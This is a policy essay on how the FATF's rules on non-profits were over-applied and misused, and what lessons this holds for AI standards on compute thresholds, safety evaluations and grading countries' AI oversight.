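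One issue was that the list of measures was still in the interpretive note, where a busy official could easily miss the change from "should" to "could". In its *Public Consultation on draft amendment text*, which closed in August 2023, the FATF conceded that some countries may have taken the examples as compulsory. It offered four options: move the list to the non-binding best practices paper, move it in full to a footnote, shrink it to one sentence in a footnote, or leave it alone. Either footnote would have only partly solved the problem, because footnotes to the note are still part of the Standards, and a ministry looking for something to copy would still find the examples there.

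In October 2023, FATF members added the limits to the Recommendation itself, where people who read only the headline rule will see them. In the wording that the Solidarity Action Network circulated to its members, countries should identify the organisations that meet the FATF definition, assess their risks and have "focused, proportionate and risk-based measures, without unduly disrupting or discouraging legitimate NPO activities". FATF members also acknowledged that many NPOs' own rules may deal with the risk well enough, in which case governments need not add anything. They specified that countries need not require NPOs to report suspicious transactions or vet people as banks do. They also replaced the word "supervision", which the FATF generally uses for banks and other regulated businesses, with "oversight" and "monitoring".

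The FATF published *Combating the Terrorist Financing Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations* (2023) with the new text. It is the fourth version of a best practices paper that dates from 2002. According to the accompanying web page, *Best Practices on Combating the Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations* (2023), it was the first FATF best practices paper on any subject to include bad practices. These include intrusive supervision without regard to risk, limits on NPOs' access to funds and bank accounts, and forced closures in the name of FATF compliance, all of which an internal review had recorded in 2021. The paper warns against using its good examples "as a checklist of requirements". Officials and charities can argue for years about what is proportionate, but a ministry has less room to argue if a measure like its own is among the bad examples.

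The paper also excludes trade unions from the definition, along with organisations that mainly do research or campaign for policy changes and don't raise or pay out funds for charitable causes. These exclusions may be the most useful part of the revision, but they appear in non-binding guidance. An official who wants to cover a human rights group can still cite the definition in the Standards and argue that any group that accepts grants is raising funds for "social" purposes. A standard should therefore include its exclusions, because readers can ignore them in guidance, but leave examples to the guidance, because readers treat examples as orders.

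Finding the organisations that meet the definition also creates a risk of abuse. The FATF suggests that countries draw on information about the size, staff, board members, donors and finances of organisations across the non-profit sector. A fair regulator needs some of this information to leave most of them alone, but collecting it would also give a government a good pretext for listing its critics' donors.

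### Cosmetic edits or a lost excuse

Alsancak and Reimer thought the revision was likely another cosmetic tweak and doubted that "editorial changes to a handful of PDFs" would satisfy the people who had campaigned for them. The FATF had already tried new wording in 2016, and misapplication continued and in some places got worse, with Nicaragua among their examples. They also argued that campaigners had concentrated on Recommendation 8, the rule on charities, while authoritarian governments learned to use the other standards. Better wording in that recommendation would not help the investigative journalists, opposition politicians and independent businesses who have lost access to their accounts or gone to prison under unrelated financial crime laws. Alsancak and Reimer wanted the FATF to train its reviewers to notice over-implementation, to hear complaints and to penalise governments that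 wilfully abuse its standards.

The FATF itself calls the 2023 changes "clarificatory amendments", which gives their charge some support. Yet Alsancak and Reimer welcomed several of the changes. They thought the exclusion of research and advocacy groups should help to protect those groups, and that the statement on bank-style duties gave campaigners "a vital tool". Nigerian civil society groups had recently got NPOs removed from the list of organisations with such duties, and campaigners elsewhere can now quote the FATF when they make the same demand.

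Clear text does much more to reduce over-implementation than misuse. A nervous official who registers every village association because the note seemed to require it will probably stop, eventually, when the note plainly doesn't. A government that wants to close a human rights group will look for another legal basis, though it may lose some support from foreign ministries and judges who had accepted the first one. The gain is smaller than the campaigners hoped for in 2016, but over-implementation may be the larger part of the problem in many countries.

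*Rethinking Risk* proposes the more radical option of abolishing Recommendation 8. Countries would assess non-profits under Recommendation 1, together with every other sector, and would deal with any remaining risk under Recommendations 24 and 25, which concern the ownership of companies and trusts. The paper argues that not every risk of terrorist financing needs its own recommendation. A separate rule marks non-profits as suspect to both banks and governments, even if members word it politely.

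Having no separate rule for charities would have been the right choice in 2001, but repealing Recommendation 8 is harder to justify now. Governments would keep the laws they passed to comply with it and would have no obligation to reopen them. Non-profits would lose the passages they now quote against their own ministries. And if Alsancak and Reimer are right that authoritarian governments already use the whole body of standards, such a government could cite Recommendation 1 instead. The best argument for repeal is that Recommendation 1 has protected small charities better since it was rewritten in 2025 to stress proportionality. In June 2026 the FATF also changed Recommendation 6 so that sanctions do not block humanitarian aid. If members repeat these protections throughout the standards, they will have less reason to keep a separate rule for charities.

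### Where AI rules draw the line

Most AI rules that single out advanced models start with the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Before training starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will use, but nobody can measure how dangerous the model will be. Regulators can also check the number of operations against chips and electricity bills.

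| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that took more than about 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, unless they can rebut the presumption | Safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
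| EU AI Act, modified models | Anyone who alters a model with more than a third of the computation that went into the original | A provider's duties, with documentation limited to the changes |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with further duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework for the larger companies |

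The thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and the lowest one covers some modest projects. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters is small enough to run on a good laptop. Training it on 4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. Universities and non-profit institutes train models of this kind. These models would exceed the EU's lower threshold, but would need about sixty times as much computation to reach the one for systemic risk.

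The EU lets providers who publish an open-source model's parameters under a free and open licence skip the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. According to guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, it also doesn't apply if the licence limits use to research or non-commercial purposes. A university group that restricts its model to researchers as a precaution can therefore have more paperwork than one that allows any use. The Act separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but a group that puts its parameters online can't be sure that only scientists download them.

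People who modify models are the largest group whose coverage under the Act is in doubt. Hospitals, start-ups, translators of small languages and thousands of hobbyists fine-tune models, which means training them a little further on their own data. The Act does not say when such a person becomes the provider of a new model, with all the duties that follow. The Commission's one-third rule exempts nearly all of them, since fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. But the rule appears in guidelines that do not bind the courts, a weakness shared by the FATF's exclusion of trade unions and campaigners. A cautious hospital lawyer who reads only the Act might still advise against fine-tuning a model.

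The FATF also used size as a stand-in for risk. In the 2012 note, members directed the measures at NPOs with a large share of the sector's money. Size was a poor indicator, since the Birmingham plotters needed only $23,000. Governments largely ignored the size criterion anyway. Computation is a much better indicator of a model's abilities than a budget is of a charity's exposure to terrorists, but the connection weakens as developers learn to get more out of each operation. A fixed threshold will miss capable models that use less computation, and it will cover more ordinary models as chips get cheaper.

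Specialised models are the hardest case. In 2023 President Biden issued an order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, requiring companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower number made sense because a small model that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin. But academic biologists were beginning to work at close to that scale, most of them to find medicines or understand evolution.

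AI standard-setters also need to avoid naming a whole group as the problem, and open-weight developers are the group most likely to be named. Open-weight models are vulnerable because people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, but the FATF could have called charities vulnerable in 2001 too. Standard-setters need to identify which of these models have abilities that would do serious damage without the safeguards, and most don't. The incidents that led to the White House Accord involved agents that OpenAI and Anthropic ran themselves. But those are incidents that companies chose to disclose, so they have the same defect as the FATF's 102 cases and don't show that open-weight models are safe.

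### A loose clause and a tighter one

Suppose a group of governments wants an international standard on safety evaluations and has a few weeks to write it. The following clause is invented, but most of its faults come from Recommendation 8.

> Advanced AI models are particularly vulnerable to misuse, and countries should ensure that nobody can use them to cause serious harm. Their developers and deployers should carry out safety evaluations that include testing by an accredited evaluator, registering the model and checking the identity of its users.

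"Advanced" is undefined, so each country will define it, and a country that fears a bad review will choose a broad definition. A "deployer" could be a school with a homework assistant. No country can ensure that nobody causes harm. The last sentence may have been intended as a set of good ideas, but it will become three legal duties in a hundred countries. A university laboratory that tests other people's models for dangerous abilities might need accreditation, and it would have to identify itself to every company whose model it wanted to examine.

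A tighter version, also invented, might look like this:

> 1. Countries should identify the developers in their territory that have trained a general-purpose model with more computation than the annex specifies. Before such a developer first uses the model, inside or outside the company, it should test the model for the dangerous abilities listed in the annex. If it finds any of these abilities, it should adopt safeguards in proportion to the risk and test the safeguards too.
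> 2. People who study, test, host or adapt a model that someone else trained are not developers under this standard, unless they adapt it with more than a third of the computation specified in the annex.
> 3. This standard does not require countries to license models, accredit evaluators or make anyone check users' identities. A country that imposes evaluation duties on people outside paragraph 1 should not present them as a requirement of this standard.

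The outside evaluators, registration and identity checks now go into a guidance paper as options, each with a note on when it is worth the trouble. The paper should also include examples of bad practice, such as a cloud company closing a university's account because researchers there were testing a model for dangerous abilities.

The second version leaves gaps. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model would not have to evaluate it. But stripping them may take only a few hours on a rented chip, and a person with bad intentions would not carry out the evaluation anyway. The original developer is in a much better position to act. It can expect people to remove the safeguards, so it should test the model without them before publishing the parameters, and the annex could require this. The second version also leaves out small biological models, which need their own clause with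 a definition that biologists have helped to write. Lowering the general threshold to include them would also bring in every chatbot of the same size.

The threshold in the annex will become outdated, so members need a quick way to change it. The rules could let them raise it by a simple decision but require a consultation before they lower it, because a lower threshold brings in people who had no reason to follow the debate. FATF members held no such consultation in 2001, and according to Alsancak and Reimer, charities took almost ten years to work out the source of their troubles.

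Many people who want strong AI rules will dislike paragraph 3 most. A country could still license models or accredit evaluators under it, and some may have good reasons to do both. But a minister who proposed either measure would have to defend it in parliament as the government's own idea.

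## Grading countries against a standard

Under the newer text of Recommendation 8, a government still has to satisfy its assessors, so a ministry drafting a law on charities will want to know which laws have earned other countries good marks. If assessors look only for what is missing, careful wording in the Recommendation will not stop the ministry from adding more rules.

### How a mutual evaluation works

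The FATF reviews countries in rounds. The fifth began in 2024 and runs on a six-year cycle, under procedures that the FATF (2022) last amended in June 2026. The Plenary normally discusses two or three reports at each meeting. It schedules countries mainly by the age of their last report, which should ideally be between five and eleven years old, and then by their risk and the size of their economy and financial sector. According to the Institute for Financial Integrity, the countries expecting visits in 2026 included the United States, China, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, with Britain and 14 other jurisdictions to follow in 2027.

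The country first submits a description of its laws, about fifteen months before the Plenary debates its report. Under the procedures that the FATF (2024) updated that October, this deadline also determines which edition of the Standards applies. If members change a Recommendation later, assessors deal with the change in the follow-up.

The assessment team has five or six people, mostly officials from other member countries, according to Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force*, an essay on the American evaluation. The team usually includes a lawyer, a bank supervisor and someone who has investigated financial crime. It reviews the country's laws and rates the country on each of the forty Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.

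They also judge whether the laws work, rating the country high, substantial, moderate or low on each of eleven "immediate outcomes". Outcome 10, which matters most to charities, covers whether the country keeps terrorists from raising and moving money and from abusing NPOs. A country can do well on the laws and badly on the outcomes, for example if it has a modern offence of terrorist financing that no prosecutor has ever used.

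The team visits for two or three weeks to judge the outcomes. It meets ministries, police, prosecutors, supervisors and a sample of private firms such as banks, casinos and estate agents. It can also meet NPOs, but the number and selection vary, so it may never meet a charity that lost its bank account.

The assessors then draft a report, the country disputes parts of it, and outside reviewers check it for quality and consistency. The Plenary debates the points still in dispute and adopts the final ratings, together with a "roadmap" of key recommended actions. The country has three years to carry these out. If it fails, it automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of concern. The FATF's 2024 procedures give "sufficient peer pressure" as one purpose of the follow-up.

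### Getting on and off the grey list

A bad enough report can send a country to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF committee that prepares the lists. In the fourth round, which produced the reports behind most current listings, any one of these results was enough:

- a rating of partially compliant or non-compliant on 20 or more of the forty Recommendations;
- one of those two ratings on at least three of six central Recommendations, which cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions;
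- a rating of low or moderate on nine or more of the eleven outcomes, with at least two lows;
- a rating of low on six or more outcomes.

The country then usually had a year to improve before the group reviewed it closely. If the main faults remained, the FATF agreed an action plan with its government and put it on the grey list. To get off the list, the country has to complete the plan, and assessors visit to check that the reforms are real.

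These thresholds caught many poor countries with small banking sectors, where little of the world's dirty money goes. FATF members therefore approved new criteria in June 2024 (FATF, 2024). The review group now gives priority to a country with bad results only if it (1) is a FATF member, (2) is on the World Bank's list of high-income countries and has more than two banks, or (3) has financial assets above $10 billion (previously $5 billion). The FATF measures assets as broad money, roughly the cash and bank deposits in the economy.

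Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed are exempt unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk. Even then, they may get two years to improve. The FATF expected the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the new round.

The new criteria don't remove any jurisdiction already on the list. In June 2026 the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, bringing the total to 22 (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). The four removals on 30 October left 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Six of these were least developed countries at the time (Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen). The blacklist still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.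 Newsroom America reported that the FATF wants active countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only enhanced checks on business with Myanmar.

Tom Keatinge of RUSI thought the 2024 criteria should come with higher standards for the financial centres that "continue to facilitate global illicit flows", according to *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (RUSI, 2024). Now that Monaco is off the list, the British Virgin Islands is the only well-known offshore centre on it. The new criteria make it easier for poor countries to stay off the list without making it harder for London or New York to get good marks.

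### Does listing work, and what does it cost?

The political scientist Julia Morse has the best evidence that listing changes laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries changed their laws on terrorist financing more than other countries did. Morse argues that markets enforce the standards, because governments respond to banks and investors, who treat the list as information about risk. One of her cases is Thailand, which passed new laws after the FATF moved it to a harsher list in 2012.

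This is good evidence that pressure produces legislation, though not that the legislation reduced terrorist financing or spared harmless groups.

The best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing is in an IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), which uses data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Growth, interest rates, politics and many other things also affect capital flows, and a researcher who picks the control variables by hand can influence the result. So Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to pick them from a long list, then estimated how flows differed when a country was on the grey list.

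Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of GDP on average. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9% and other inflows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. The parts don't add up to the total because each figure is a separate estimate.

An effect of 7.6% of GDP is very large, since many developing countries don't receive much more than that in a normal year. The method can control only for measured factors, and the FATF doesn't list countries at random. A government that neglects its financial laws may also be neglecting its courts or heading for a debt crisis, and investors would leave such a country even if it weren't listed.

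Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a much smaller effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), which studied international payments through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use. Countries on the grey list received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change, and there was only limited evidence of an effect on trade. This estimate is easier to believe, but it is based on the number of payments, and one cancelled investment could matter more than thousands of small transfers. Robert Kudrle similarly found that an older blacklist had no consistent effect on tax havens.

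Individual cases don't settle how much harm a listing does. Just Security blames Mauritius's place on the FATF grey list, where it was added in February 2020, for lost investment, more difficult payments and the country's inclusion on the EU's and Britain's own high-risk lists. Inclusion on those lists does follow fairly directly from the grey list. But Mauritius depends partly on tourism and closed its borders a month later because of the pandemic, so it would have lost money in 2020 even without the listing.

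Vietnam's experience suggests that listing does not always cause severe economic harm or bring prompt reform. Vietnam joined the grey list in June 2023, and in 2024 foreign companies invested about $25 billion there, a record at the time. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, reported that the FATF had put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

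Listing probably does some harm to most countries, and much more to those with few banks and little else to attract investors. The harm also depends on how other governments use the list. Until June 2026, British law required firms to make enhanced checks on customers in countries on either list. It now requires these checks automatically only for the three blacklisted countries, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Firms must still make them wherever they find a high risk for other reasons, and a cautious bank can still count grey-listing as such a reason.

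The average effect is not a finance minister's main consideration, though, because nobody can promise that his country will be another Vietnam, and his officials will put the figure of 7.6% of GDP in his briefing.

### Too little costs marks, too much does not

A country would probably be marked down if a ministry left a risky charity unsupervised, but for most of the FATF's history it could supervise ten thousand harmless ones without penalty.

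The FATF found much the same fault in its own work. In February 2021 the Plenary set up a project team to study the side effects of the Standards, and in October it published the team's findings in the *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021). Under Outcome 10, fourth-round assessors were already supposed to consider whether a country had avoided "disrupting or discouraging legitimate NPO activities". The team found that assessors had not checked this consistently. In most reports they noted whether measures were based on risk, but did not consider whether those measures were proportionate or focused.

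The team also could not tell how much the point affected the rating when assessors did consider it. The rating for Outcome 10 seemed to depend mainly on how well a country carried out sanctions against terrorists, such as freezing their assets, so a country that froze assets promptly could probably close a few charities without lowering its rating.

Assessors wrote even less about the right to a fair trial and the right to challenge a freezing order. The team found that assessors had largely left out possible abuses linked to the Standards, even when "credible and reliable sources" had widely reported them. However, the team noted that examining these matters was not a core purpose of the evaluations.

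The thresholds for listing had the same bias. Recommendation 8 is not one of the six central Recommendations, so a bad mark on it counted only as one of the 20 that put a country at risk of listing. If assessors in the fourth round had marked down every government that mistreated charities, almost none of those governments would have come noticeably closer to the grey list. By contrast, bad marks on customer checks and two other central Recommendations were enough by themselves to put a country at risk.

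There are fair reasons for some of this imbalance. The FATF exists to fight financial crime, and its assessors are bank supervisors and prosecutors, who have little experience of judging harm to a women's group or a refugee charity. Doing too little is also easier to see than doing too much, because anyone can check whether a law is missing, but there is no record of a charity that never opened. Other bodies already review human rights, including the UN Human Rights Council, but finance ministers worry little about its reviews. If the FATF leaves the matter to others, the only grade that worries finance ministries will still be the one that rewards heavier laws.

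### A ministry's sums

A hypothetical example shows how a sensible government can end up with the worse law. A ministry is choosing between a targeted law that covers only charities at real risk and a blanket law that covers all charities. Both would work equally well against terrorists. The ministry thinks the targeted law carries a 30% chance of grey-listing, because assessors may mistake restraint for laziness, and the blanket law a 10% chance. Grey-listing would cost the government 100 units, where a unit might be a million dollars. The blanket law would cost charities 25 units in fees, delays and abandoned projects.

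| | Targeted law | Blanket law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listing | 30% | 10% |
| Expected cost of listing to the government | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
| Cost to NPOs | 0 | 25 |
| Total expected cost | 30 | 35 |

The targeted law has a lower total cost than the blanket law, 30 against 35. But the government bears only the listing cost, which is 30 under the targeted law and 10 under the blanket law, so it picks the blanket law even if it does not dislike charities.

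The blanket law saves the government 20 units. If assessors also penalised excess, the ministry would choose the targeted law when its expected penalty was more than 20 units. The penalty has to be larger if assessors often miss the excess. If they notice it half the time, the penalty must exceed 40 units.

A lower mark on Recommendation 8 would probably be a much smaller penalty than that. To work through the grey list alone, a penalty would have to raise the chance that a country with the blanket law is listed from 10% to more than 30%. The FATF will not list countries for harassing charities at that rate, and it probably shouldn't, because much of the harm would fall on people who had already lost their charities.

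It is easier to lower the chance of being listed under the targeted law. That law looks dangerous only because the ministry expects assessors to misread it. If assessors reliably gave good marks for well-argued restraint, and that chance fell from 30% to 12%, the blanket law would save the government just 2 units and a mild penalty would be enough. Published reports that praise a country for leaving low-risk charities alone may therefore achieve more than a harsh report on a country that restricted them.

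Making the grey list less painful would help less than one might expect. If listing cost 50 instead of 100, the government would expect to lose 5 under the blanket law and 15 under the alternative, so it would still choose the blanket law. The total cost of the blanket law would be 30, twice the alternative's 15. However, the penalty needed to change the government's choice would fall from 20 to 10.

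The blanket law would be the better choice if it cost NPOs 15 instead of 25. Its total cost would then be 25, against 30 for the other law, but a penalty above 20 would still push the government towards the other law. Assessors therefore need some idea of how much harm a measure does before they punish it, because a flat penalty for strictness would push some governments towards laws that are too lenient.

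Real ministries don't know these percentages. They rely on consultants' advice and what they remember happening to a neighbouring country. If fear leads them to guess 60% for the targeted law, the penalty has to exceed 50. That is a good reason for the FATF to publish how often restraint has led to a bad rating.

### Marking countries down for excess

In February 2024, FATF members revised the assessment method to match the text of Recommendation 8 they had adopted four months earlier. Assessors must now check whether a country's measures respect the limits in that text. The change covers the reports that the Plenary has debated in the fifth round, because a country's submission date determines which version of the method applies.

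India's 2024 evaluation gives an idea of what assessors do with such limits. Just Security reports that the FATF rated India "partially compliant" on Recommendation 8 and raised concerns about burdensome registration and audit rules for NPOs. It also criticised long pre-trial detention under the financial crime laws, including of human rights defenders. Just Security attributes this to the updated Recommendation, but assessors visited India in November 2023, before members changed the method. Assessors could evidently mark a country down for burdensome rules before that change if they chose to.

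The lower mark did India very little harm. India's overall results were good, and the FATF put it in regular follow-up, the lightest category. In the terms of the invented example, the penalty was far below 20.

Belgium also got "partially compliant", in a report published in December 2025. Just Security quotes the finding that Belgium lacked a "targeted, risk-based approach" and adds that it had not identified which NPOs were at high risk. The problem was largely that Belgium had done too little work. A ministry could respond by studying its charities and leaving most of them alone, or by sending all of them a questionnaire. A country can therefore get the same rating for doing too much or too little, and someone who reads only the table of ratings can't tell which.

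The American evaluation is a harder test. Assessors visited in March 2026, and Just Security expected the report in late 2026 or early 2027. Just Security argues that the government has used the language of counter-terrorism against organisations it regards as political opponents. Officials threatened the tax-exempt status of non-profits and told law enforcement agencies to investigate their funding. They also greatly increased the number of criminal networks that the law treats as terrorists, which exposes charities to prosecution for working in areas those groups control.

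The Charity & Security Network, where one of the essay's authors works, sent the FATF a report in December 2025 and suggested a rating of "partially compliant". It had surveyed 20 non-profits and 11 donors and financial institutions, which described delayed grants and emergency relief, higher compliance costs and the closure of some partner organisations. A survey this small can show that these problems occur but not how often. It also can't easily separate the effects of financial crime rules from those of government funding cuts, which hit American non-profits in the same period.

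Assessors could reasonably object that some of this is outside their job. A speech attacking charities is not a measure against terrorist financing, and a threat to a group's tax status may have nothing to do with Recommendation 8. But when officials investigate who funds a charity and justify the investigation as a defence against terrorism, their actions are much closer to what the Recommendation covers. If assessors leave those investigations out of their report too, other governments will be able to cite the omission as a precedent.

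The politics make a frank report difficult. The United States helped to found the FATF, and the dollar gives the grey list much of its force. In January 2026 the US president ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations. Just Security thinks the FATF is safer than most from a US withdrawal, partly because Washington would lose its outsized influence there. Even so, delegates have to agree the report by consensus, with the Americans in the room, and will be tempted to soften it.

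The assessors' reasons will be more informative than the rating. A "partially compliant" rating for patchy guidance to banks would be much like the Belgian result. It would be far stronger evidence that the 2024 change matters if the assessors found that particular investigations or designations had unduly disrupted lawful work and recommended action to stop them. Even then, the United States would face no serious prospect of being listed over one Recommendation, and the example would mostly influence smaller countries that care more about their ratings.

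### Grades for AI oversight

The AI institutes in the international network have no counterpart to the mutual evaluation. They have tested models side by side three times, which helps them compare methods, but they don't send teams to inspect one another's work and publish ratings. Companies that answer the OECD's questionnaire report on themselves. The Paris signatories' planned repository of results would cover models, not the governments that oversee them.

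Peer review among the institutes would be worthwhile. One institute could rerun a sample of another's tests and see whether it got the same results, which a FATF assessor can never do with a bank. Reviewers could also check whether an institute has enough staff and independence to report bad news about a domestic company. They would need to work faster than the FATF, which takes fifteen months from submission to debate, by which time most of the tested models would be obsolete.

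The reviewers should also look at the problems caused by tests that are too strict. An institute naturally publishes the vulnerabilities it has found, and a longer list makes it look more useful. False alarms are harder to count, as are university projects abandoned because a permit took too long.

The nearest thing to a country report so far is a study by researchers, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led it for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. It assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, sorting each into tiers, from S at the top through A, B and C to D, on 22 indicators. The indicators cover areas such as laws, testing, incident reports, emergency plans, legal responsibility and international cooperation.

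For each indicator, the researchers use public documents to answer a handful of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Based on the answers, they assign a tier using published conditions. They don't add the tiers into a total, and they ask readers not to treat the results as a ranking. They warn that a "no" means only that they found no evidence, so a country with a poor government website may look less prepared than it is.

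They find that countries have done more to write rules than to carry them out. About two-thirds have reached the top two tiers for setting standards, but only about a quarter have done so for incident reporting and a fifth for controls on how companies deploy AI systems. That supports the view that too little implementation is the larger problem for now.

None of the 22 indicators would lower a country's tier for excessive regulation, and some reward it. To reach the top tier for legal responsibility, a country needs legal provisions on the duties of developers, providers, organisations that use AI, regulators and ordinary end users. If it decides that people who chat with a model at home should have no special duties, it can get no higher than A. For control over deployment, a country can reach the top two tiers only if an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since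 the start of 2024. A country whose regulators persuaded every company to fix its problems before release could get no higher than B.

A hypothetical country has an AI law with licences for high-risk systems and a power to suspend them, but it has never suspended one. Its companies disclose nothing about their safeguards, and it has no arrangements for AI services from abroad. Under the published conditions, it would get B for its laws, C for deployment control and D for cross-border enforcement. If the government then banned a foreign chatbot for accurately describing the president's business dealings, the ban would count as a prohibition of a specific product, a restriction on deployment and an administrative decision about a foreign provider. The country's grades would rise to A for its laws, A for deployment control and B for cross-border enforcement.

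Qiao and colleagues surely did not intend this. They require records of action because a country can adopt a rule without implementing it, which is also why the FATF began to judge outcomes as well as laws. But a count of actions does not show whether a ban was justified. Although they advise that responses should differ according to urgency and possible consequences, their grading, like the FATF's before 2024, does not take proportionality into account.

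The indicator on public participation comes closest to a check. It gives credit for holding public consultations, explaining what officials did with the comments and having a complaints channel that covers AI. These measures are good and might have helped charities in 2001. But the complaints channel is for problems with AI, not with the rules on it. A government could also consult everyone, explain why it disagreed, require every university laboratory to have a licence and still get at least an A.

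This matters little while the study has no consequences. If the parties to a trade agreement or a government that controls chip exports used such tiers, ministries would work through the conditions line by line, and the chatbot ban would become an easy way to move up a tier.

### What a two-sided score would measure

A fair score would separately record the developers a country should have covered but missed, and the people it covered although the standard leaves them out. Suppose a country has four developers above the threshold for safety evaluations, and 200 university groups, independent testers and small firms outside the standard. Its regulator makes all four developers test their models and puts 150 of the others under the same duties. A neighbour with the same numbers makes three of its four developers test and puts no duties on the 200 others. A score that counted only the developers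 above the threshold would rank the stricter country first, with 100% against 75%. A score that counted both errors would also record that the stricter country wrongly covered 75% of the others, while its neighbour covered none.

Assessors should grade the two results separately and give the top rating only to countries that do well on both. If they averaged the results, a country could make up for missing the most dangerous developer by treating hobbyists leniently.

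Reviewers could count the wrongly covered groups from a register, but measuring the harm takes more work. They could find out how many weeks a university group waits for permission to test a model, how many accounts cloud companies close because of a national rule, and how often an appeal restores one. People who gave up before they applied won't appear in these records. To find them, reviewers would have to question a random sample of researchers instead of waiting for complaints.

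The largest companies would complain the most, because they have an incentive to call any duty excessive. The score should therefore count duties as excessive only when they fall on people the standard doesn't cover. Developers above the threshold have lawyers and lobbyists, and can argue with the people who set the threshold if they object to it.

Countries that deliberately go further than the standard are a harder problem. FATF members wrote a limit into Recommendation 8, so assessors can mark down a government that exceeds it. Many governments would refuse to sign an AI standard that limited their own laws in this way, and some will have good reasons for stricter rules. Reviewers could still publish how many small groups a country's rules cover and what compliance costs them, without turning the number into a grade. They could give bad marks only to governments that blame the standard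 for duties it doesn't contain. This check would be weaker than the FATF's, but governments might accept it.

Reviewers also need to decide which countries to grade. The FATF took 35 years to adopt its current rule for sparing small, poor economies. A body that graded AI oversight could use a similar filter from the start and review only countries with a developer above the threshold or a very large data centre. Ministries in other countries would not have to worry about a grade, so they would have one less reason to copy another country's blanket law.

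## How governments over-apply and misuse a standard

Grades and lists give governments a reason to legislate, and they give a government that already wants to silence someone a respectable excuse. Outsiders can't see a government's motive for a measure, but they can check four things.

| Sign | A government in a hurry | A government that wants cover |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors asked for | It does what they asked, but too broadly | It adds powers that they never mentioned or advised against |
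| What the standard requires | It treats old or optional wording as binding | It goes beyond every version of the text |
| When it acts | Soon after a bad report or a warning | Before an election, after a critical news story, or once the threat of listing has passed |
| Whom it acts against | The whole sector, including groups it likes | Its critics, while similar groups carry on |

The signs can conflict, and one law may contain clauses of both kinds. Officials can also write a law in a panic and find another use for it years later. The test therefore works better on a single clause, raid or arrest than on a whole law.

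Recognising over-application or misuse also requires knowing what the FATF asked for. Mutual evaluation reports are public, but letters to governments usually aren't. U4's *The impact of anti-money laundering and counter terrorist financing regulations*, a survey of cases by an anti-corruption research centre, notes that the FATF publishes no minutes or voting records. A government can therefore describe the pressure on it however it likes.

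### Laws written in fear of the list

The Civic Advisory Hub, an African research and advocacy group, calls the hurried reaction to grey-listing "grey list induced panic". Just Security's *Civil Society Donors Should Heed the Risks of FATF Grey List-Induced Panic* describes the Hub's study of how governments, banks and donors reacted in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, South Africa, Zimbabwe, Cameroon, Nigeria and Burkina Faso. The Hub found that listing sometimes improved a country's laws, but more often led to rushed and overlapping laws, wider powers for the security services and new restrictions on civil society. The FATF has grey-listed all eight countries at some point, so the study has no unlisted country for comparison.

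Kenya went on the list in February 2010, received a further warning in June 2012, and enacted the Prevention of Terrorism Act that October. Passing a major law only four months after a warning fits the Hub's account. But the FATF did want Kenya to make terrorist financing a crime. Kenya also had its own reason to hurry, because its army had entered Somalia a year earlier and the Islamist group al-Shabaab was carrying out attacks in Kenya in retaliation.

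Kenya's later actions look less like panic. In 2015 the government made unfounded accusations against two well-known human rights groups, Muslims for Human Rights and HAKI Africa, and wrote to foreign governments demanding that they stop funding the groups. The donors refused. The FATF had taken Kenya off the list in 2014, so an imminent listing can't explain those letters. When the FATF listed Kenya again in 2024, it asked the government to revise its NPO rules so that they matched the risk and did not disrupt legitimate work, according to The Conversation's *Kenya’s greylisting for weak action on money laundering and terrorism financing*.

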